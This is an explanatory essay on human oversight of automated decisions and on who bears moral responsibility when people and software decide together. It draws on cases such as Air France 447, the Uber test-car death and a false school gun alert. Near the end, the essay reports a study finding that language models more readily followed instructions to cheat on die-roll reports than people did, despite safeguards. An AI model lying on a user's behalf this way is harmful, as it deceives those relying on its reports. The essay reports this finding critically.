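Colorado's 2024 AI law would have let people appeal harmful decisions by high-risk systems, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one due to take effect in January 2027.

Another Californian effort, SB 7, would have required employers that relied mainly on software to discipline or dismiss a worker to have a human reviewer gather other relevant information. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, and SB 947, introduced in 2026, revived the effort. Requiring a reviewer to gather other information comes closer to an independent check than requiring them to look at the software's output, although the records they gather could still contain the same mistake.

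### Green's objection

These rules assume that a person can find and correct the software's mistakes. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills, and concluded that this assumption has little support. He sorted them by their main approach:

| Approach | Documents | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | An organisation can escape the rule by adding a token reviewer |
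| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People often overrule software when it is right and follow it when it is wrong |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | None of the documents defines the term precisely, and the measures they suggest do not reliably help |

Some of his evidence comes from American courts that give judges a score for the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Judges often overrode recommendations to release people. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so their discretion added a bias that was not in the score.

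He also cites a study of live facial recognition in London, in which police judged matches correct at three times the true rate. The Metropolitan Police's recent figures suggest that almost all its alerts are now correct, so officers who trust them will usually be right. Whether people rely too much on software therefore depends partly on how accurate it is, which can change.

Green's second objection is that an ineffective check can do harm by making bad software seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court recognised that the program had flaws but relied on judges' discretion to limit their effect. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score.

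Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the court needs evidence that judges can tell good scores from bad ones. The court could reply that a score can be one consideration among several, changing some sentences without determining any by itself. But judges would still need to be able to give the score the right weight.

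By describing the same software in two ways, an agency's managers can also take credit when it works and blame staff when it fails. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but answered critics by calling it a "second opinion" that staff would review.

### Institutional oversight

Green wants agencies to justify a system before they use it, and he does not want them to remove people and let the software decide. First, the agency writes a report explaining why the software is suitable and giving evidence that any proposed human check works. The public or an elected body then reviews the report, and the agency may not use the software until it is approved.

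Some uses would be banned outright. Green puts police facial recognition in this group, because he thinks it would be unjust even if it were accurate. For other uses, the answer depends on how trustworthy the software is and how much the decision requires individual judgement:

| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy software** | People decide, with help from software only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
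| **More trustworthy software** | Software makes most or all decisions | People decide, with help from software only if research shows a benefit |

Michigan's unemployment system shows why the second question matters. Good software could calculate an overpayment from accurate wage records because the task requires little individual judgement, but deciding whether a claimant meant to deceive the agency requires much more. Under Green's scheme, Michigan might have automated the calculation but not the finding of fraud.

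If people and software will work together, Green wants experiments on the combination, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the officials who will use it. The agency would keep monitoring how staff use the software, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities. For public approval, he suggests copying a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it.

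Green's scheme would take time and money, and a council might approve a popular but harmful system. Approval can also become outdated if an agency changes its process, as HMRC did when it moved the payroll check after its child benefit pilot. The scheme would have protected families only if the approval had required HMRC to keep the check at the start or seek approval again before moving it.

### The case for keeping the requirement

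One defence of Article 14 is that the AI Act does not rely on human oversight alone. Under the article, oversight should address risks particularly where they persist despite the act's other requirements. These include risk management, good data, record-keeping and accuracy (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). A company therefore cannot lawfully sell an inaccurate high-risk system just because somebody will check its output. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a similar view among AI governance specialists, who said oversight is not meant to be a catchall.

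This answers part of Green's second objection. He was writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, and he acknowledged that it included some bans and required makers to assess their systems in advance. But his main complaint also applies to the final act, because Articles 14 and 26 do not require public approval or require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

Another defence is that better design could make human checks work. Green accepts that this is an open question, and mentions one promising method, which is to have people judge a case before they see the software's answer. But he doubts that design can solve the problem, because judging a prediction can be harder than making one, particularly when the software predicts better than the person.

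That is a good argument against asking a reviewer to reassess the same data, but it is weaker when the reviewer has other evidence. The officer who telephoned the bakery, for example, did not need to predict fraud better than the model. Some reviewers also do well with much the same information as the model. The Northwell radiologists removed nearly eight errors for each one they added.

Green also argues that even perfect oversight would make an unjust system harder to oppose. This seems a poor reason to leave the system's errors uncorrected, since lawmakers can ban a technology that police should not use at all.

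Regulators would also need a way to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that no clear standard defines when oversight is "effective" or when someone understands a system's limits well enough. Regulators can easily check for a training certificate or a stop button, but neither shows that anyone will notice an error.

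Planting errors for reviewers to catch could measure results, but a single pass mark would not suit every system, because reviewers who reduce one system's errors can add errors to the decisions of a more accurate system.

The company selling an AI system sometimes lacks the information an overseer needs. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank on a hypothetical hiring system that uses another company's language model to read CVs and score applicants. They turned the act's requirements into a list of questions for developers, but found that the model's supplier may not disclose enough for the developers to answer them. The employer may then struggle to oversee the system, because recruiters cannot allow for weaknesses they have not been told about. The questions may help a company identify the information it lacks, but the researchers have not yet tested how well they work in practice.

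Human oversight can also be defended for reasons other than accuracy. Most of Green's evidence concerns whether people improve decisions, so it does not rule out Anna's need to be heard or to contest a refusal. But he also points out that a right to human review after a decision puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to seek a review. In Michigan, only about 7% of the fraud findings reached a judge. An agency can reduce this burden by contacting people before it acts. HMRC, for example, now gives families at least a month to reply before it suspends their payments.

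## Who is morally responsible when people and machines decide together

An agency can repay a family without deciding who deserves blame. Similarly, when Air Canada tried to treat its chatbot as responsible for its own answers, the tribunal held the airline liable and ordered it to pay the passenger, but did not have to find that any employee had behaved badly. Blaming a person is a more serious judgement than holding an organisation liable. Philosophers disagree about whether anybody deserves blame when a harmful decision has passed through software and several people, none of whom saw the whole case.

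### Knowledge and control

On the usual view, people deserve blame for a harm only if they knew what they were doing and could have done otherwise. Matthias says in *The responsibility gap* that they must know the particular facts surrounding the action and be able to choose among suitable alternatives.

Ignorance and lack of control are not always good excuses, because people can be at fault for getting into that position. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but chose to drink before driving. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) uses this example to explain tracing, which means looking for an earlier moment when the person did have knowledge and control.

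In Anna's case, several people have a partial excuse:

| Who | What they may not have known | What they may not have controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who built the model | That the agency would give it another woman's wages | Whether anybody checked the flags properly |
| Tax officials who supplied the wages | That the agency would match records by name | How the agency used the records |
| The agency's managers | That this particular flag was wrong | What the reviewer decided that day |
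| The reviewer | That the wages belonged to someone else | What was in the file, and how long each check could take |

On most views, blaming the software makes no sense, because it cannot understand Anna's resentment or feel that it has wronged her.

These excuses are not equally good. Suppose one flag in 200 is based on another person's wages, and the agency handles 1,200 flags a day. If its managers know the rate, they know there will be about six victims today, even though they cannot know that Anna is one of them. They also decide how much time reviewers get. The reviewer has a better excuse, unless a careful person would have noticed a clue in the file, such as an address in the wrong city.

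Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it is older than AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that corrupt data make it worse, since a wrong record can result from a series of small contributions by different organisations. But each person's blame does not necessarily shrink when more people are involved. If two officials each had the time and a good reason to telephone the bakery, but neither did, each may be as much to blame as if they had been the only official involved.

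### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias argued in 2004 that some machines leave nobody to blame. He started from the ordinary view that the manufacturer is responsible if a machine fails to work as its manual describes. If it works as described, the operator is responsible, because the manual transfers control to the operator by setting out what to expect.

It is hard to hold either the manufacturer or the operator responsible for a machine that keeps learning while in use. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and the operator did not choose it. Errors are also unavoidable, since the system learns by trial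 and error. If blame requires knowledge and control, nobody can justly be blamed for the executive's wait.

A responsibility gap arises when a harm occurs and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame. Matthias accepts that such harms already occur. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is at fault and society bears the loss. He worries that learning machines will make these cases common, and that people will not give the machines up.

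Matthias's argument depends on the claim that blame requires being able to predict the particular harm. He considers the reply that a manufacturer can know statistically how a machine will behave, but rejects it because statistics cannot rule out errors. Yet people often deserve blame for harms they could predict only statistically. A company that sells heaters knowing that one in 10,000 will catch fire cannot excuse itself by saying that it did not know whose house would burn. Whether it is to blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable and whether it did enough to reduce it. Matthias partly concedes this when he allows that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

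If this is right, the gap is much smaller than he thought. It contains only the harms that occur even when everyone takes reasonable care, which makes them similar to ordinary accidents. But it is still hard to say what reasonable care requires with a new technology.

Matthias also argues against human oversight as a solution. He describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would be pointless, he says, because if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine. This is true of the rural clinic but not in general. In the Swedish breast screening trial, a radiologist looked at every mammogram and the software still cut the reading workload by 44%. His other examples are harder to answer. A person cannot supervise a machine that acts too fast to follow, or one that has information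 the person lacks.

Responsibility can also be hard to assign when a system doesn't use machine learning. Michigan's fraud system and Britain's child benefit scheme didn't use it, but their errors were hard to trace to one person because several organisations had handled the data and the decisions.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people use "responsibility" for at least four things, and that each can go missing separately:

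| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How it could be missing in Anna's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody did wrong and has no good excuse | Everyone involved could fairly say that they had no way to foresee or prevent the refusal |
| Moral accountability | People can explain their actions to one another | The reviewer can say only that the software flagged her |
| Public accountability | Officials explain and justify their decisions to the public | A private contractor keeps the model's workings secret |
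| Active responsibility | People recognise a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to fulfil it | Engineers and managers each assume that the others test for mixed-up records |

Matthias was writing about the culpability gap. Distinguishing it from the other gaps matters because a remedy for one can leave the others open. If the law makes the agency pay Anna automatically, she gets her money without finding out what happened. If engineers make the model easier to explain, she can learn that the wages raised her score, but learning this after the refusal does not show that anyone could have prevented it.

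The four may not all be gaps in the same sense. In a culpability gap, people may have acted wrongly, but each has a legitimate excuse, so nobody can be blamed. But an agency that cannot explain a decision has arguably broken a duty to explain it, so the agency can be criticised. A doctor who cannot explain a decision is not excused because the software is a black box if she could have chosen not to rely on it. Giubilini, in *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, similarly suggests that the debate about gaps in medicine reveals obligations that health professionals had before AI arrived.

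The duty to explain also has a different basis from blame. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, connects it to the people who are affected by a decision and may demand reasons for it. Anna can reasonably ask why she lost her benefit even if nobody did anything wrong.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also criticise the view that existing standards are enough. Simpson and Müller, for example, compare AI to bridges. Society accepts that a bridge sometimes collapses even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, as long as the risk is as low as technology allows and no one bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have long-established standards for bridges but not for AI, so the comparison assumes an answer to the difficult question of what those standards should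 be. They also object to letting technical experts decide how much risk other people should bear.

Their reply is persuasive about new systems, but it gives no reason to expect a permanent gap in responsibility. As regulators, courts and professions settle what a careful hospital or benefits agency must do, it should become easier to say who failed to do it.

### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments wanted people to remain in control of attacks but few had said what control meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, since a person in the loop may only push a button when a light comes on. They propose two conditions that a system must meet, and they count the people and procedures around the software as part of the system.

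The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of its wolf pictures. It often gave the right answer, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

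Anna's agency fails the same test. It refuses claims on the grounds that people have hidden their wages, but it would have refused Anna's claim whether or not she had hidden any. Calling the bakery makes the outcome depend on whether she hid wages, so an independent check improves tracking.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. Control can fail when one person meets the first requirement and another meets the second. An engineer may know that the model cannot detect mixed-up records but assume that the reviewer is responsible for catching them. The reviewer may accept that responsibility but believe that the model has already checked the records, so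 neither of them prevents the error.

Neither condition for meaningful human control requires a person to approve every decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control if it has its own lanes. Meeting the conditions also does not make a system good. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, the attack may be under meaningful human control, and the commander is plainly to blame.

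This leaves open whose reasons count. A system that cuts spending by refusing doubtful claims might track its managers' reasons very well while ignoring Anna's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons, but people often disagree about which reasons are relevant. Their theory also borrows from a view of free will on which people can be responsible even if earlier events caused their choices. Someone who thinks that nobody ever truly deserves blame would reject this view but could still use the two conditions to design safer systems.

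The tracing condition can also be too easy to satisfy. One well-informed director could meet it for a million decisions a year. The public would then have someone to question, but the director might not have been able to prevent every error.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the people who work with it can absorb the blame even though they had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation at their expense.

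One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in charge. One of them raised the nose, which slowed the plane until the wings lost lift. The correct response was to lower the nose, but by then the plane was at such an extreme angle that the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, as if the pilot had made a mistake.

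American news reports focused on the pilots. They gave less attention to the sensors, which Airbus had begun replacing on this model but not yet on this aircraft, or to how the younger pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automation instead of flying by hand. Elish finds a similar pattern after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators there made serious mistakes, but the control room had no instrument that directly showed the cooling water level.

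A third case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her as one, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested Uber was probably not at fault and the backup driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would also look at Uber's decision to test unfinished software on public roads, and at Arizona's decision to allow such tests to attract technology companies.

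Elish chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Press reports blamed the computer, not the technicians. She suggests this was partly because investigators had spent months studying the causes before the accidents became widely known, and partly because the technicians could not have seen that the machine was malfunctioning.

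Her claim is mainly about how the public assigns blame, and a person in a crumple zone may still deserve some of that blame. The Uber driver may have been streaming a television programme when the car hit the pedestrian. If so, she was at fault for not watching the road, but that does not excuse a company that relied on one bored person to catch its software's failures.

A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone may look alike because in both, the people with the most power over the system escape blame. But in a true gap nobody deserves blame, while in a crumple zone people blame somebody who deserves little or none, often overlooking others who deserve more.

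### Denying the gap, or welcoming it

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman distinguishes those who doubt that these gaps exist from those who think they exist but need not worry us.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can be responsible for what autonomous weapons do, much as they can be for what soldiers do under their orders. It can be enough that the harm depends reliably on whether the commander gives the order, even if the commander does not control each shot. This weaker notion of control fits a deliberate attack well, but it may include too many people in a case like Anna's. For example, the refusal also depended on the tax office supplying the wage data. To separate the culpable from those who merely contributed, we would also need to consider what each person knew or should have known.

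Daniel Tigard denies the gap more generally in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new technology, and thinks some of its practices, such as correcting bad behaviour, could extend to machines. Retraining the model could protect the next claimant, but it will not satisfy Anna if she wants somebody to recognise that they wronged her. Tigard's argument therefore succeeds only if holding someone responsible is mainly a way to improve future behaviour and does not also require someone who can understand the complaint.

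Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more willing to suppose that these gaps exist, but challenges people who worry about them to say when they occur and why they are bad. Explaining why they are bad is harder than it looks, because nobody is to blame for a lightning strike either, and most people see the strike as a misfortune for the victim without seeing the lack of blame as a further moral problem.

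Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that if people expect to escape blame, they have less reason to be careful, victims may find it harder to get compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat. These are partly predictions about behaviour, so evidence could settle them. A law that made agencies pay for every wrongful refusal could compensate victims and encourage care without blaming anybody. If it worked as well as blame, that would support Königs's position on this part of the argument. It would do less to encourage care at an agency that treated the payments as a routine cost.

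John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face choices in which every option wrongs somebody, such as which of two patients should get the last intensive care bed. They can pretend that the choice was not tragic, make it themselves and live with the guilt, or pass it to another person, who then bears the guilt. Danaher thinks that passing it to a machine could reduce this burden, as long as people accept that nobody is responsible for the result.

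This argument is somewhat persuasive in the intensive care doctor's case, although somebody must still decide how the machine should rank patients, and that choice may be just as tragic. The argument is weak in Anna's case, where nobody had to choose between two wrongs because a telephone call would have revealed the mistake. An agency that wanted to avoid criticism might still describe ordinary understaffing as a tragic choice.

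### Who was to blame at Kenwood High School?

The false gun alert at Kenwood High School involved people at almost every step, which makes it a useful test of these views. Each of the main parties has something to answer for and something to say in its defence:

| Party | Possible ground for blame | Possible excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert, the vendor | Its reviewers allegedly passed on an image that showed no gun | The schools' own staff were supposed to check the alert again |
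| The principal | Reported an alert that staff had already cancelled | The cancellation was easy to miss on a phone, and waiting could have been deadly if the gun had been real |
| The school system | Let a cancelled alert reach the police by another route | Its official check worked, and it says that it had trained principals |
| The police | Did not discover the cancellation before confronting a teenager at gunpoint | Officers had received a report of an armed person |

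Matthias's argument hardly applies. The software's exact mistake was unpredictable, but both the vendor and the schools knew that false alerts were common, which is why they employed people to check them. The alert also did not have to lead to armed officers. Himmelreich and Königs could treat this as ordinary human responsibility, divided among people who took more or less care.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions suggest that the school system is mainly responsible. Tracking failed because the police still came after staff had cancelled the alert, when there was no longer a reason to send them. Tracing depends on whether any school official understood that a principal could bypass the cancellation and accepted responsibility for preventing it. If nobody did, the officials who designed the procedure may still deserve blame for not finding out, since a simple rehearsal could have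 exposed the problem.

Elish's account suggests being careful about blaming the principal, the last person to handle the alert before the police did. But calling the principal a "crumple zone" would be too generous if the principal had the time and means to check whether the alert was still active. The principal's attempt to contact the safety staff makes the mistake more forgivable, but it may still have been unreasonable to call the officer before getting an answer.

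The views differ most on what responsibility would remain if everyone's excuse were good. Matthias would call the result a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would add that the schools and police still owed Taki Allen an explanation and had a duty to change the procedure. Königs would ask why it would be so bad for nobody to deserve blame, as long as Allen received compensation and the schools fixed the problem. Danaher might say the principal faced a tragic choice between delaying the response to a possible gunman and sending armed officers towards a student. Letting the software call the police would have spared the principal that choice but sent officers to many more false alarms.

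Someone can also deserve blame without anyone being able to establish who. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a gap is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Better records can help when the problem is a lack of knowledge. At Kenwood, the times of the alert, the cancellation and the principal's report allow much more precise questions about each person's conduct.

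### How people assign blame

Experiments on whom people blame offer some support for Elish's idea. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

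A reviewer who fails to correct faulty software is in a similar position, so the public may be too forgiving of the software. Awad and colleagues similarly suggest that juries might put too little pressure on manufacturers to make shared-control cars safe. But the participants read short descriptions of fatal crashes, and they might judge a wrongful benefit refusal differently.

Other research suggests that people could also shift blame towards machines. In the abstract of a review, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame*, Bigman and colleagues predict that people will see robots as more responsible for wrongdoing as the robots become more autonomous. They expect this to depend on whether a robot seems aware of its situation and seems to act intentionally and freely. A company might therefore attract less blame for a wrong answer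 if it came from a chatbot with a name and a polite apology than if it appeared on the company's website.

Mock-jury studies have examined doctors. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer and was then sued. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem. These are the approximate shares of participants who sided with the patient:

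| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

Participants blamed the radiologist only slightly less, or no less, when an AI had made the same mistake, and they blamed the radiologist more for overruling a correct AI. In the brain bleed case, they were more lenient if they also learned how often the AI was wrong.

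A radiologist who misses a bleed after an AI warning may really be more blameworthy, because the warning gave them more reason to look again. Jurors who blame them more need not be irrationally prejudiced in favour of AI. Even if half of the AI's warnings are false, a warning means a 50% chance of a bleed, which is high enough to justify a very careful second look. But a radiologist who looked carefully and made a reasonable judgement was not careless just because the AI turned out to be right. Jurors who know the outcome may find it hard to distinguish carelessness from a reasonable judgement that turned out to be wrong.

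The experiment also covered only missed disease. It did not test how jurors treat a radiologist who follows a false alarm and causes needless surgery, so it cannot show whether fear of lawsuits pushes radiologists to agree with AI in general.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer told 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose, and whose patient was then harmed. If the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice. If it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not provide similar protection. Doctors may therefore gain less than they expect from overruling an AI in favour of normal practice.

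### When delegation makes dishonesty easier

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, reports 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, on what people do when they can hand a task to a machine. In some of the studies, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying.

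About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by giving it explicit rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Cheating increased most with the general goal, which let participants get the machine to lie without telling it to. Only about 12% to 16% of those who set a goal remained honest.

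These people have a poor excuse under the usual conditions for responsibility. They could foresee that a machine set to maximise profit would probably exaggerate, and they were free to choose accuracy. If they felt innocent because they had never ordered a lie, that feeling was a poor guide to their responsibility. The same applies to a manager who never asks for a wrongful refusal but sets a target that staff or software can meet only by refusing valid claims. In such cases, there may seem to be a responsibility gap only because someone found it convenient to be vague.

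Köbis and colleagues also found that language models were much more likely than people to follow instructions to cheat fully. The safeguards the researchers tried reduced this but did not always prevent it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that involving people can do more than catch honest errors, because an employee may refuse to carry out a dishonest instruction.

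None of these experiments can settle who deserves blame. If most people blame the driver more than the car, they may be responding to a real difference, such as the driver's ability to pay attention, or they may be overlooking the engineers. Deciding between these explanations requires a moral argument. The findings are better evidence about incentives. A radiologist who expects jurors to punish disagreement with the AI may defer to it, and a manufacturer that expects jurors to blame the driver may spend less on safety, whether or not the jurors are right.

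They can also show that a judgement depends on something that should not matter. For instance, if people blamed a chatbot's owner less merely because the chatbot had a human name, that would be a good reason to distrust their judgement.

### Does adding a reviewer close the gap?

Adding a reviewer can close a gap in culpability if the reviewer can discover and prevent the error. If an officer has 12 minutes, the bakery's telephone number and the authority to release Anna's money, but approves the refusal without looking, that officer deserves blame. The officer can also explain the decision to Anna, which helps with accountability. A reviewer who has only the file and no power to delay the decision meets neither condition for blame. Adding this reviewer puts a name in the log and may create a scapegoat, but it does not close the gap.

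Some philosophers think that people can close the responsibility gap by voluntarily accepting responsibility. *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022) discusses the view that a military commander can and must accept liability in advance for any harm that autonomous weapons cause. It defends a milder view, that people can make themselves answerable for such harm, even after it has happened. Nyholm and Lang argue that people involved in using opaque AI in healthcare should share some responsibility for its results even when they are not strictly blameworthy.

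Accepting responsibility for a system's decisions is an attractive idea for a hospital director who chose the software and can change it. Patients would know whom to ask, and the director would have a strong reason to monitor the results. But accepting responsibility doesn't give people knowledge they lacked, so it makes them answerable but not guilty. A reviewer who must sign 200 decisions a shift to keep a job is also hardly accepting responsibility voluntarily. An employer could use those signatures to shift responsibility from the people who set the workload to the reviewers.

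The earlier staffing example gives a rough way to separate the two. Reviewers with three minutes for each case miss 96 of the day's wrong flags, while reviewers with 12 minutes would miss 36. So about 60 of the 96 missed errors come from the lack of time, not from the reviewers' carelessness. If managers knew these figures and could have hired more staff or flagged fewer claims, they are responsible for those 60. If they asked for more staff and ministers refused, the ministers are responsible.

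Even a full check would have missed the other 36 errors. Some reviewers may have been careless in these cases, and some errors may have been undetectable with any evidence the agency could reasonably have obtained. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the undetectable ones, but the agency would still owe those claimants their money, an explanation and an easy way to appeal.
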